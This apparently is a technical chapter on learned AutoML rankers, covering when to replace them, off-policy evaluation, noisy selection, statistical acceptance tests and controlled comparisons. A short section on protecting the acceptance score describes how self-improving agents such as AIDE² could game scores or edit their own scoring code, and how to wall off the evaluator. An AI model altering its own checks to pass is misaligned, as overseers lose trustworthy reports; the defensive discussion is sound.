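MMR(λ) = α · (predicted score of λ) − (1 − α) · (highest similarity between λ and any configuration already run)

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between quality and variety. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, such as past scores, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The simplest version, MeanMMR, uses the past average as the predicted score. In the small example, it runs D first. The other three have the same average, so it next runs the one least similar to D. This is C, with a similarity of 0.877, compared with 0.934 for B and 0.998 for A. C is the best choice if the model's predictions are right. With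 this small change, ranking by past average overtook random search on the XGBoost list.

MeanMMR never uses the new task's results to decide what to run. The averages are fixed, and the similarities depend only on which configurations have already been run, so the order is set before the search begins and is the same for every new task. MeanMMR is therefore in effect a portfolio. The order can respond to results only if the predicted score comes from a model that learns during the search. Witting and colleagues tried MMR with ridge regression as this model, and once well tuned it did about as well as the Bayesian model with expected improvement. They adopted the Bayesian version, which needed no tuning, whereas MMR with ridge regression required them to choose both α and the penalty strength.

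## Deciding when a new ranker should replace the old one

A ranker reflects the tasks, configurations and hardware in its run history. These change, so its maintainers have to train new versions and decide whether to use them. The ranker in use is the *incumbent*, and a new version that might replace it is a *challenger*. Comparing the two is difficult because most challengers differ little from the incumbent, scores are noisy, and the incumbent chose most of the configurations in the run history.

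### One turn of the cycle

The closest documented example from production concerns database queries, not AutoML. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes QO-Advisor, which adjusts how Microsoft's data-processing system SCOPE plans its jobs. Once a day, QO-Advisor goes through the records of past jobs and uses a learned model to propose switching at most one of SCOPE's 256 planning rules on or off for each job. It recompiles the job with that change and drops the proposal if the estimated cost goes up. It then runs some of the remaining jobs outside production, both with and without the change. A second model predicts the saving in computing time from the amount of data read and written, and the change goes live only if the predicted saving is at least 10%.

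The same cycle for a ranker would look like this:

1. Add the latest runs to the run history.
2. Train a challenger on it.
3. Test the challenger offline, using stored scores from tasks outside its training data.
4. Send a random share of new searches to the challenger and the rest to the incumbent.
5. Accept or reject the challenger by a rule fixed beforehand.
6. Keep the old ranker in working order, in case the new one disappoints.

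Random assignment in step 4 matters because the challenger might otherwise get the easier tasks. The live trial also checks step 3, since offline gains don't always last. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 40% of jobs did worse when the team re-ran them a week later. To find out why, they ran the same jobs ten times each with nothing changed. Finishing time varied by more than 5% for over 90% of the jobs, so a single comparison could show very little. Total processor and input/output time varied that much for fewer than half of the jobs, so the team made it the target instead.

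### When to retrain, and how much

A change that makes part of the run history incomplete or out of date is a better reason to retrain the ranker than the passage of time alone.

| Change | What it affects | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks of a familiar kind | Very little | Update the ranker, or refit it if that is cheap |
| Tasks of a new kind | Which earlier tasks are relevant | Refit, and test on the new kind separately |
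| A new setting or a wider range | The encoding of configurations | Run some configurations from the new region, then refit from scratch |
| A new model family | The ranker has no past scores for it | Run it on earlier tasks, then refit from scratch |
| New hardware or software versions | Costs and failures, sometimes scores | Repeat a sample of old runs to see what has changed |

New model families probably require the most computation of these. In the past-score design of Witting and colleagues, a new algorithm with 201 entries, as many as XGBoost has, would require 201 × 51 = 10,251 runs before the ranker could suggest any of those entries. A ranker that takes settings as input can work with fewer runs, but its predictions for the new family are guesses until it has some runs from that family.

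AutoGluon's portfolios show how often this happens. Version 1.4 added several new model families, including TabPFNv2 and TabM, and a new portfolio that uses them. That portfolio varied with dataset size, but AutoGluon's *What's New* reports that version 1.5 went back to one fixed portfolio for all datasets. The recommended preset in version 1.6 is again based largely on new model families.

Whether to update or refit depends on the design. Bayesian ridge regression on past scores has no pretraining to repeat, since a new task only adds one number to the description of each configuration. RGPE adds one Gaussian process for the new task. With a neural ranker, the builder can either keep training the old network on new runs or refit from scratch on the whole history. Continued training takes little compute, but the network may get worse on older kinds of task, and the result depends on the order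 in which the data arrived. Refitting avoids both problems. A sensible compromise is to make small updates between occasional full refits, and to require every new version to pass the test before it replaces the old one.

A finished search also adds fewer scores to the history than one might expect. After the hospital's 200 runs, 3,423 of the 3,623 configurations still have no score on its dataset, and the 200 that do are ones the incumbent ranked highly.

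### Judging a challenger by the incumbent's runs

If the history holds every score for every task, as TabArena does, the builder can easily test a challenger offline by replaying its searches from the stored scores and comparing its regret with the incumbent's. A few other fields have similar tables. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Sets the Neutral MLIP-DFT Gap in Non-Covalent Binding*, attempted nine methods of computing binding energies on each of 5,567 pairs of molecules and recorded the result, the computation used and any failure. They could then replay 40 rules for choosing a method without new calculations. They caution that replays of fixed rules and frozen models are closest to real use, whereas rules that learn from the log during the replay may receive more feedback than they would in practice.

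Ordinary run histories have large gaps. Suppose that an old ranker chose between configurations A and B on 100 similar tasks. It ran A 80 times, with a mean score of 0.70, and B 20 times, with a mean of 0.80. The old ranker's average was therefore 0.72. A challenger would pick B 90% of the time. The usual way to estimate how it would have done is *inverse-propensity scoring*, which reweights each recorded run:

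V = (1/n) Σᵢ [ p_new(aᵢ) / p_old(aᵢ) ] · rᵢ

Here aᵢ is the configuration in run i, rᵢ is its score, and p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the challenger and the old ranker would choose it. Each run of A gets a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, because the challenger would choose A less often. Each run of B gets 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The estimate is

V = (80 × 0.125 × 0.70 + 20 × 4.5 × 0.80) / 100 = (7 + 72) / 100 = 0.79

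The new ranker looks better by 0.07, but most of this estimate comes from 20 runs. Because the weights are so uneven, the 100 runs provide about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. If luck had raised B's average by 0.02, the estimate would have been 0.018 too high. The probabilities must also be specific to each task. If the old ranker tended to choose B on easy tasks, B's average of 0.80 would partly reflect how easy those tasks were.

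The method fails completely if the old ranker never ran B. All 100 runs are then of A, each weighted by 0.1, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.07. If B would have averaged 0.80, the correct answer is still 0.79. More runs from the old ranker would not reduce this error. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that its size equals the expected reward from the choices the old system never made, here 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72.

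Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on how the builder writes the score. If the score is the negative error rate instead of accuracy, A scores −0.30 and the estimate becomes −0.03, so the challenger appears to have an error rate of only 3%. The formula in effect gives every missing run a score of zero, which is the worst possible accuracy but a perfect error rate. A common correction is to divide by the sum of the weights. For accuracy, this gives 0.70, which looks reasonable but assumes that B is as good as A.

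Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. The first bars the new system from any choice the old one never made, so it can never learn that B is better. The second fills the gaps with predicted scores and is only as good as those predictions. The third is limited to new systems that rarely make unrecorded choices. They found the third particularly effective, but it too favors new systems that resemble the old one.

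None of these supplies the missing facts about B, which can only come from running B. A ranker that always runs its top suggestion gives every other configuration probability 0, so its log has gaps almost everywhere. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) notes that logs from several systems can sometimes fill each other's gaps. A more dependable method, which *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) mentions, is to give every choice at least a small probability while the system is in use. The run history must then also record the probability with which the ranker chose each configuration.

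QO-Advisor collects its training data by choosing rule changes uniformly at random. This doubles the number of test compilations, which is acceptable because compiling a job takes little compute compared with running it. In AutoML, every random choice requires a full training run. If a service uses 10% of its 200,000 yearly runs to try random configurations from a list of 3,623, each configuration gets about five or six runs, compared with 100 if the service draws only from the 200 most promising.

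Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that uniform choice gives the best protection against the worst case when nothing is known about the options or the future challenger. But in their simulation with 10,000 options, where the system under test used only the ten best, 1,000 records drawn from the ten most promising options gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 drawn uniformly from all the options. If the challenger is still unknown, they recommend a moderate preference for promising options. For a ranker, that could mean drawing most random runs from the leading few hundred configurations and a few from the entire list.

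Even good random data only supports estimates for single choices. A search makes 200 choices, each depending on earlier results, and the weight for a whole search is the product of 200 ratios. If the challenger were 5% more likely than the incumbent to make each choice in a recorded search, that search would get a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Single-choice estimates are useful for discarding bad challengers early, but to compare complete searches, the builder needs a full table of scores or a live trial.

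### The best of 99 worthless challengers

Suppose an automated system produces 99 challengers, all as good as the incumbent, and scores each one once with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.01. The highest of 99 normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring challenger will appear about 0.025 better than it is. If the incumbent is also scored once with the same noise, it has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the highest score. A system that always adopts the top scorer would therefore replace the incumbent 99% of the time without any improvement.

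The lucky score can also do harm later if it becomes the bar for the next challengers, because a version that is truly 0.01 better then has only about a 7% chance of clearing it. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the version with the best grade so far. They acknowledge that a single noisy comparison can install a false incumbent and derail the search that follows.

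The same thing happens when people tune ordinary models. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs, leaving out runs that improved the test score by less than 0.001. In about 60% of the rest, selection on validation scores did no harm, because the final choice did at least as well on the test data as every earlier leader of the search. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the configuration the search started from. The problem was much more common in some collections than others, and TabRepo was among the worst affected. They also cite a large study of Kaggle competitions that found little overfitting even though entrants tested models repeatedly on the same public data. The effect of selecting on noise therefore depends on how large the noise is compared with the real differences.

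*Repeated scoring* is the most direct remedy. An average of 25 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.002, so the best of the 99 challengers would appear only 0.005 better than it is. Scoring every challenger 25 times would take 2,475 evaluations, but scoring each one once and then rescoring only the leader takes fewer. The new scores must replace the leader's original score, because only the original was inflated by the luck that made this challenger the leader.

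SMAC saves effort similarly when comparing configurations. Thornton and colleagues explain that a new configuration must beat the incumbent first on one data split, then on two, and so on up to all the splits on which the incumbent has a score. Most poor candidates drop out after one or two splits. Each time the incumbent survives, SMAC tests it on another split, so the evidence about it grows. *SMAC3* (2021) describes the same idea, called racing, for problems where a configuration has to work across many tasks, which is close to a ranker's situation. Racing can be too strict when single comparisons are noisy. For example, a challenger that beats the incumbent on 60% of tasks has a 40% chance of being eliminated in the first round.

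*A required margin* also keeps out challengers that scored well by luck, but on its own it keeps out good ones too. If the incumbent's true score is known, a margin of 0.033 leaves only a 5% chance that any of the 99 worthless challengers passes. A challenger that is truly 0.01 better would then pass about 1% of the time. Averaging 25 scores per challenger allows a margin of 0.0066 at the same 5% risk, and the better challenger then passes about 96% of the time.

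*Fresh held-out tasks* help reveal whether a challenger scored well only because it happened to suit the tasks used before. Repeated scoring on those same tasks can't reveal this. A task stops being held out once it has helped decide whether to accept a challenger, because later challengers descend from the winner. Fresh tasks therefore run out, and reserving them also has a drawback. Schneider and colleagues describe a study of 118 datasets in which holding back extra data for the final selection made the chosen models worse.

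Allowing a small loss at each replacement is risky because the losses can accumulate. If a builder accepts cheaper challengers that are at most 0.005 worse than the incumbent, ten replacements can add up to a loss of 0.05. Jean Feng and colleagues studied this gradual decline in medical prediction software in 2021, under the name "bio-creep". A builder can prevent it by also comparing every challenger with one fixed reference version.

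### Acceptance tests with an error budget

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that changes its own code only after finding a formal proof that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for systems whose quality must be measured in noisy experiments. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system can use any data to find a promising challenger. It must then freeze the challenger, the score and the test, set aside part of an overall error budget, and collect new paired comparisons with the incumbent. It adopts the challenger only if the test succeeds. A failed or interrupted attempt still uses its share of the budget.

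The budget limits the probability of *ever* accepting a challenger that is no better than the incumbent. If the limit is δ, attempt number k can have an error probability of

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

For δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. The shares never add up to more than 0.05, however many attempts there are. Attempts may depend on earlier results, as long as each test is valid given everything that happened before it.

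One suitable test works like a series of bets on the challenger:

Eₙ = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λXₙ)

Xᵢ is the challenger's score minus the incumbent's in comparison i, scaled to between −1 and 1, and λ is the fraction staked, fixed beforehand. The system accepts the challenger once Eₙ reaches 1/αₖ. If the challenger is no better, the bets don't make money on average, and the probability that Eₙ ever reaches 1/αₖ is at most αₖ. The builder can therefore check the result after every comparison and stop at any time. An ordinary fixed-sample test becomes invalid if someone keeps checking it until it succeeds.

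Suppose each comparison counts as +1 when the challenger finds the better configuration and −1 when the incumbent does, and λ is 0.5. On the first attempt, E must reach 40, which takes ten straight wins, or 13 wins and two losses. By the tenth attempt, it must reach 2,200, which takes 19 straight wins. Counting wins can show that the challenger wins more often than it loses, but the challenger could still have higher average regret if its few losses are large. The builder must therefore decide beforehand whether win rate or average regret matters.

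Wu and colleagues tested the protocol on a small numerical integration problem where they knew the true quality of every option. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals each. When the system adopted anything that looked better in eight comparisons, 76.5% of the sequences included at least one change that brought no improvement. With the protocol, none did, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%. However, the protocol needed about nine times as many comparisons. On a stricter version of the problem, the eight-comparison rule led to no such changes either, so the extra comparisons brought no benefit.

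A simpler rule also did well. Giving every challenger a fresh test at the 5% level, with no overall error budget, produced no errors on the first problem and cost slightly less. In synthetic tests, the budget reduced the share of sequences with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and the stricter tests rejected real improvements, which made the final results worse. An error budget seems most useful when software generates hundreds of challengers, or when one bad acceptance would do serious harm. For an engineer who tests four challengers a year, a fresh test for each is probably enough.

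There is little evidence from real model training. In a demonstration with an image classifier, the protocol accepted a first change that raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. It rejected a second, which had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on fresh samples. The revised paper no longer counts several earlier results on another image dataset and a simulated lunar landing as certified improvements, because the recorded bounds didn't support them.

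Another drawback of any fixed lifetime budget is that each attempt has to meet a stricter standard than the last. In one of the synthetic settings, a real improvement had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level but less than a 5% chance at the level used for the tenth attempt. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) states the general problem as two conditions. The error probabilities of all the tests must add up to a finite total, or bad changes accumulate, and the probabilities of accepting good changes must add up to infinity, or improvement stops. Collecting more evidence for later attempts can help, but starting a new budget whenever the old one runs low removes the guarantee.

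*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no procedure that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject everything else if the proposals can be arbitrary programs that refer to the procedure itself. This matters little for a ranker with a fixed number of runs per search and a finite list of challengers, because the paper also shows that correct decisions are possible under such limits, at least as measured by the chosen score.

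A more practical difficulty is that accepting a ranker changes the data that later challengers learn from, and perhaps also the tasks that users submit. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a method that builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine, tries to correct for these shifts, and does not accept doubtful changes. According to Wu and colleagues, the combined system has not been proved safe.

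### Protecting the acceptance score

Statistical tests reduce the risk of accepting a new ranker because of luck, but a ranker can also score well in ways that aren't useful. Selection favors whatever raises the acceptance score, so this can happen without any intent. If the score covers only completed searches, a ranker can raise it by proposing configurations that crash on difficult tasks. If the score ignores compute, the ranker may propose very large models. If it uses validation scores, configurations with erratic results have an advantage because their lucky runs look excellent.

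One safeguard is to keep the score that guides the search separate from the score that decides acceptance. In AIDE², the agent under test receives only a public score while it works on a task. The system then grades the agent's chosen solution on private data, and the average of these private grades decides whether the rewritten agent replaces the current one. The agent therefore can't tune its solutions directly to the private data. However, the program that writes new versions receives the grades of earlier ones, so after dozens of rewrites the private score has also guided the search. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the results on four further benchmarks that had not been used for selection.

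The scoring code needs protection too. One of the scoring scripts in AIDE² crashed on all its test cases if any single case failed, and an accepted version of the agent included a patch that stopped this. The patch fixed a real bug, but a system that can change its own scoring code could also distort its scores. The protocol of Wu and colleagues doesn't let a challenger change the evaluator, the confirmation data or the record of the error budget. For a ranker, it could be enough to run the acceptance test under an account that the training code can't write to.

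### Fallback, rollback and what operators publish

A fixed search method such as random search or Bayesian optimisation makes a good permanent fallback, because a damaged run history can't affect it. It can also be given a small random share of live searches for comparison with the ranker. If the ranker's lead shrinks, the ranker may be out of date, even if each new ranker beat the one it replaced. These searches also record configurations that the ranker would not have tried.

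Rolling back requires a saved copy of the old ranker, the matching encoding of configurations, the same software versions and the list of configurations the ranker could choose from. Runs that the rejected ranker added to the history remain there and will influence the next challenger unless the builder uses the origin field to exclude them. Small changes are easier to undo, which is one reason QO-Advisor switches only one rule per job. Microsoft's system for loading the changes tracks their versions.

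Little is public about how operators of AutoML services make these decisions. Google's Vizier has optimised some of the company's largest products. Song, Perel and colleagues (2022), in *Open Source Vizier*, list transfer learning among the features of its public version, but that doesn't show when Google replaces a learned component. AutoGluon is more open, since anyone can inspect its portfolios and release notes. Its *Version 1.6.0* release notes report that the new recommended preset beats the previous one 67% of the time and trains 27 times faster on the 51 TabArena tasks, but they don't give a threshold that the new preset had to reach.

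If the 67% means 34 wins on 51 independent tasks, two equally good presets would produce a result at least that favorable about 1% of the time. Under a 5% error budget, that result would pass on the first attempt but fail on the second. The reported gains for versions 1.5 and 1.6 both come from TabArena, so a win on tasks that no earlier release had used would be stronger evidence.

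## Designing tests that tell learned search from fixed search

A new ranker may beat the old one because of a longer run history, a wider list of configurations, better training code or luck. People who report such gains usually make one of three claims, and each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | What to test | What to compare it with | What to hold equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| History helps | A ranker trained on earlier tasks | A well-tuned fixed search method | New tasks, search space, budget |
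| Replacement helps | A ranker that its builder keeps updating | An earlier version of it, kept frozen | Later tasks, search space, budget |
| The system has become better at improving | The new process for building rankers | The old process | Starting ranker, starting history, total cost |

The last claim is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a service's average regret falls from 0.20 to 0.15 in one year, somebody rewrites the code that trains the ranker, and regret falls from 0.15 to 0.12 the next year. The second gain is smaller, but gains are probably harder to find at 0.15 than at 0.20. The new code also had the advantage of a longer history to learn from. To find out whether the new code is better, the builder has to rerun the second year with the old code, from the same starting point and on the same budget. If the old code reaches only 0.14, the new code is better at producing rankers,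 even though progress slowed.

### A warning from neural architecture search

Weak comparisons have already made *neural architecture search* (NAS) methods look better than they were. NAS automates the design of a neural network's structure, meaning the operations it uses and how they connect. Most NAS methods learned only within one task, so they count as fixed search methods here, but researchers can make the same mistakes when testing rankers.

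Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, noticed that published comparisons had let random search try very few architectures. One had tried a single random architecture, and another had tried 8 on a language task and 24 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They gave random search about as much computation as DARTS, a leading NAS method, and stopped training unpromising architectures early, which let it evaluate more than 300 architectures on the language task and more than 700 on CIFAR-10.

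On the language task, random search reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 56.4, compared with a published 56.3 for ENAS, another leading method. On CIFAR-10, its best error was 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS did better than random search on both tasks, with a perplexity of 55.7 and an average CIFAR-10 error of 2.76%, compared with 3.03% for random search. The specialised methods sometimes had an advantage, but it was much smaller than the published baselines suggested.

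Li and Talwalkar also built a stronger version of random search in which all candidates share one set of trained weights, so scoring them takes little compute. It reached 55.5 on the language task, and 56.5 when they repeated the experiment with other random seeds. That difference is larger than DARTS's lead over plain random search with early stopping, so chance makes the comparison harder to interpret. Of 12 NAS papers from leading conferences, none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

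*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared eight search methods on five image datasets with architectures drawn at random from each method's own search space and trained the same way. The largest gain over the average random architecture on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points, while changing the training recipe moved accuracy by more than three points. In the DARTS search space, 214 random architectures scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures twice with different seeds, the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was only 0.48, so about a quarter of all pairs swapped order.

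Random search still does not work well everywhere. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) tried it on a different search space, where 2,000 random architectures led to an average accuracy of 93.66%, against 94.18% for the best architecture available. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a later survey, notes that random search does poorly on large and varied spaces, but still recommends it as a baseline. If experts have already removed the bad options from a search space, no search method can add much.

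A similar thing has happened with *code evolution*, in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and keep the better ones. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method a $20 budget for each of nine mathematical problems. A simple baseline sampled programs in a few rounds and showed the model some that had run successfully, without favouring the best. It matched or beat the more elaborate ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, although ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost.

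On one of these problems, where lower is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers restated the problem to cover a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, and in one of three runs without them. Anyone testing a ranker should therefore check how much its builder's knowledge contributed, through the choice of search space or the wording of a prompt, before crediting the run history for the result.

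### Setting up the comparison

The test has five steps:

1. Fix the search space, the budget and the score.
2. Choose baselines and tune them as carefully as the ranker.
3. Split the tasks by family and date.
4. Run every method on the same held-out tasks.
5. Repeat the whole chain of retraining several times.

"The same budget" can mean the same number of runs or the same computing time, and the choice matters when runs fail. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) gave nine methods 24 hours of training time each, with three seeds. A normal run took five minutes, but one that ran out of memory ended within 30 seconds. Because 56% of random search's runs failed this way, it got 568 runs on average, while TPE, with 11% failing, got 317. A budget measured in runs would have counted a crash the same as a full training run. The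 24 hours excluded the time that language models spent choosing settings. This is reasonable for comparing the quality of the choices, but a user who has to pay for that time should include it.

A single final score can also hide most of what happened during the search. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) recommends reporting performance as a function of computing resources. The curve shows whether a ranker finds better configurations or only the same ones sooner.

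Witting and colleagues restrict all methods to the same list of configurations, so differences in the results come from how the methods search. Without that restriction, ordinary Bayesian optimisation could also have proposed configurations between the listed ones, so methods that tie on the list may perform differently in practice. A builder who cares about practical performance should also run a second comparison in which each method can search its full range of configurations.

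Each baseline tests a different explanation for a learned method's performance. Lindauer and Hutter distinguish random search from random *sampling*, which returns one randomly chosen candidate without testing it. Random sampling shows how good the search space is, while random search shows how much can be gained just by testing more candidates. Tuned Bayesian optimisation shows how well a method can do by learning only from the current task. A plain average ranking shows how much results from earlier tasks help without a trained model. If a neural ranker only matches the average ranking, those earlier results may be useful, but the network isn't adding anything.

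Tuning matters because fixed methods vary so much in performance. In the CASH experiments of Witting and colleagues, average regret ranged from 0.146 for the best fixed method to 0.286 for the worst, with random search at 0.195. Their ranker's regret was 0.122, so its lead could be 0.024 or 0.164, depending on which fixed method it was compared with. A learned ranker's builder has usually spent weeks adjusting it, so the fixed method should get the same number of tuning runs on the same development tasks. The final score should exclude these tasks. Yang and colleagues found that the published settings of NAS methods had mostly been tuned on CIFAR-10, and that none of the papers reported how long the tuning took.

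Splitting tasks at random is often too lenient. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes a collection of 169 public datasets that includes several versions each of a diabetes table, the Titanic passenger list and a wine-quality table. A random split could put one version in the run history and another in the test set. The ranker would then do well by memorizing which configurations worked on a near-copy. All versions of a dataset, and preferably all datasets from one source, should go on the same side of the split.

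A split by date imitates actual use, because the builder trains the ranker on tasks that existed before some date and tests it on later ones. It also shows whether the ranker copes with gradual changes in the tasks people submit. Splitting by family can give different results. The split by date matters more for a hospital group that will keep working on similar tables, but a public AutoML service needs both.

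### Repeating the whole chain

A *chain* is a series of rankers, each trained on a history that its predecessors helped collect. An early accident, such as a lucky challenger becoming the incumbent, can affect everything after it. Because that accident is common to all the held-out tasks in a chain, testing on more tasks cannot average it out.

If C repeats of a comparison between two chains all use the same T held-out tasks, the variance of the estimated gain is roughly

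σ²_chain / C + σ²_task / T

Suppose the standard deviation of the gain is 0.02 between repeats (σ_chain) and 0.10 between tasks (σ_task). One repeat with 88 tasks then gives a standard error of 0.023. Using ten times as many tasks lowers it only to 0.020, whereas running five repeats with the original 88 tasks lowers it to 0.014.

Results can differ a lot between chains. Srikanth and colleagues report that the main run of AIDE², the agent that rewrites its own code, accepted seven rewrites, while two further complete runs accepted two and four. They later compared two agents as the rewriter, with three chains each, and called the result inconclusive. Three chains are also too few for a simple count of wins, because if two processes were equally good, the new one would still win all three paired comparisons one time in eight. It would win five out of five about 3% of the time.

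Repeated measurements within a task have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a study of language models that adjust a search for useful proteins, averages results across seeds within each laboratory dataset and then gives every dataset equal weight. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, examined three stages of a search with three seeds in six settings, and treated the 54 results as six independent ones. With six results, the smallest p-value their test could give (the probability of a result this favourable by chance) was 1/64, or about 0.016.

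For *replacement helps*, one chain is enough to show that updating worked on that occasion. A claim that a retraining method generally works needs several chains. A claim that a system has become better at improving also needs several, because that improvement is a property of the whole chain.

### Shuffling the scores

The comparisons so far show whether a ranker does better. Three further controls help to show why.

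The simplest test is to shuffle the scores in the run history at random among the configurations within each earlier task, then retrain the ranker. This breaks the link between each configuration and its result but leaves the configurations, the tasks and the spread of scores unchanged. If the ranker's advantage disappears, the ranker had learned from the scores. If the advantage remains, it came from somewhere else, such as the list of candidates or a language model's general knowledge.

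A ranker given a shuffled history should not replace the fixed baseline, because false information can do more harm than no information. Suppose regret is 0.12 with the real history, 0.20 with a shuffled one and 0.15 with ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Using the ranker with its real history then lowers the user's regret by 0.03 compared with Bayesian optimisation. The 0.08 gap between the real and shuffled histories shows only how strongly the ranker relies on its history.

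Shuffling the scores in an ordinary run history also leaves intact the record of which configurations earlier rankers selected. A new ranker could learn to favour the configurations that appear most often and beat random search even though every score is wrong. A complete table such as TabArena avoids this problem.

Shuffling the run history tests what the ranker carries over from earlier tasks, while shuffling the new task's results tests whether it learns during the search. *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer* (2026) tests a search method that learns from earlier problems without using their rewards. Shuffling the rewards during this pretraining had no effect, as expected, but shuffling them during the search reduced performance by 17% under one protocol and 37% under another.

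Shuffling the new task's results is most useful for systems built on language models, since their builders cannot shuffle the pretraining data. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had language models choose 128 genes to switch off in each of five rounds, and counted the "hits" that had a strong effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 59.4 hits with real feedback and 57.6 with random feedback in one dataset, and 51.8 with real and 57.6 with random in another. Other models showed the same pattern, and Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models were relying on prior knowledge.

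That conclusion may not hold for newer models. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) found that all the language models it tested on a similar problem did worse when they no longer saw which genes had been hits. This control removes the feedback, while the earlier one replaces it with false feedback, but the result is hard to explain if the models ignore feedback.

Changing a language model's input can also change its output for trivial reasons. Chan and Mora Jimenez controlled for this in experiments on adapting neural networks that solve physics equations. They replayed points from finished searches, with the scores reassigned among the configurations already tried, and measured how far the model's next proposal moved. As a control, they left every score in place but changed its format, for example from 0.0129 to 1.29e-2. Reassigning the scores moved the proposal further than reformatting them did,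 and the difference was about as large as the effect of switching one of the proposal's 12 settings to a different category. Reformatting had no more effect than asking the same question again. The model was evidently using the scores, though they point out that a changed proposal is not necessarily a better one.

Feedback may also help regardless of its content, simply because it leads to another attempt. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) studies language models that write software tests and revise them after seeing the results. For one model, real feedback raised the held-out score by 2.73 percentage points compared with drawing the same number of fresh attempts, while placebo feedback raised it by 3.23 points. Without the placebo, the gain from real feedback would have looked like an effect of its content, which it probably was not.

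A difference close to zero still doesn't prove that real and false feedback are equally good. In that experiment, the 95% confidence interval for real minus placebo ran from −2.13 to 1.08 points, so a benefit of two points is unlikely but one of half a point is quite possible. With less data, even large effects remain possible. *FGSS-BO* (2026) shuffled past results in one part of a search system and repeated the comparison with six seeds. Correct results gave a final score 0.0275 higher than shuffled ones, with an interval from −0.0232 to 0.0850, so the true effect could be harmful or about three times the estimate. To conclude that history has no useful effect, the builder should decide beforehand on the smallest gain worth having, then check that the whole interval lies below it.

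### Varying the history and freezing the ranker

The builder next trains the ranker on different numbers of past tasks, say 0, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and plots regret against that number. Witting and colleagues draw the tasks at random and give every method the same draw, so no method benefits from a more relevant selection. In their CASH experiments, the past-score model needed about 16 tasks to overtake the best fixed method.

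If regret keeps falling as tasks are added, the history is useful and collecting more of it may be worthwhile. If the curve is flat and the ranker already beats the fixed method with *no* past tasks, its lead comes from something other than the run history. If regret falls up to 16 tasks and then levels off, the ranker has probably learned all it can with its present design, as seems to have happened with the methods based on average rankings. Regret that rises with more tasks suggests negative transfer, and a sudden drop after one task suggests that this task is a near-copy of a test task.

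Adding tasks normally adds runs too. Before collecting more data, the builder can find out which of the two matters by holding the total number of runs constant and comparing, for instance, 8 tasks with 1,000 runs each and 16 tasks with 500 each.

The remaining control is to stop the updates partway. After 50 tasks, the builder freezes a copy of the ranker while the original continues to learn, and both then search on tasks 51 to 100. Suppose average regret was 0.16 on the first 50 tasks, and on the next 50 it is 0.13 for the updated ranker and 0.14 for the frozen one. The updates after task 50 account for 0.01 of the 0.03 fall, and the other 0.02 would have happened without them, perhaps because the later tasks were easier.

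Two details can spoil this control. The frozen ranker's runs must stay out of the updated ranker's history, or that history will grow twice as fast as in normal use. Also, if a new model family appears after task 50, only the updated ranker can suggest it, so that ranker might win for that reason alone. Running both rankers again on just the configurations available to both shows how much of the gain comes from better ranking.

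A test can also freeze the code that builds the rankers instead of freezing a ranker. Both sides keep retraining and collecting their own runs, but one side uses the old training code throughout. An updated ranker can beat a frozen one just because it has seen more data, so the test with frozen training code is the one that bears on whether a system has become better at improving. Srikanth and colleagues ran this kind of test when they compared two rewriters.

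### Tasks that a language model may already know

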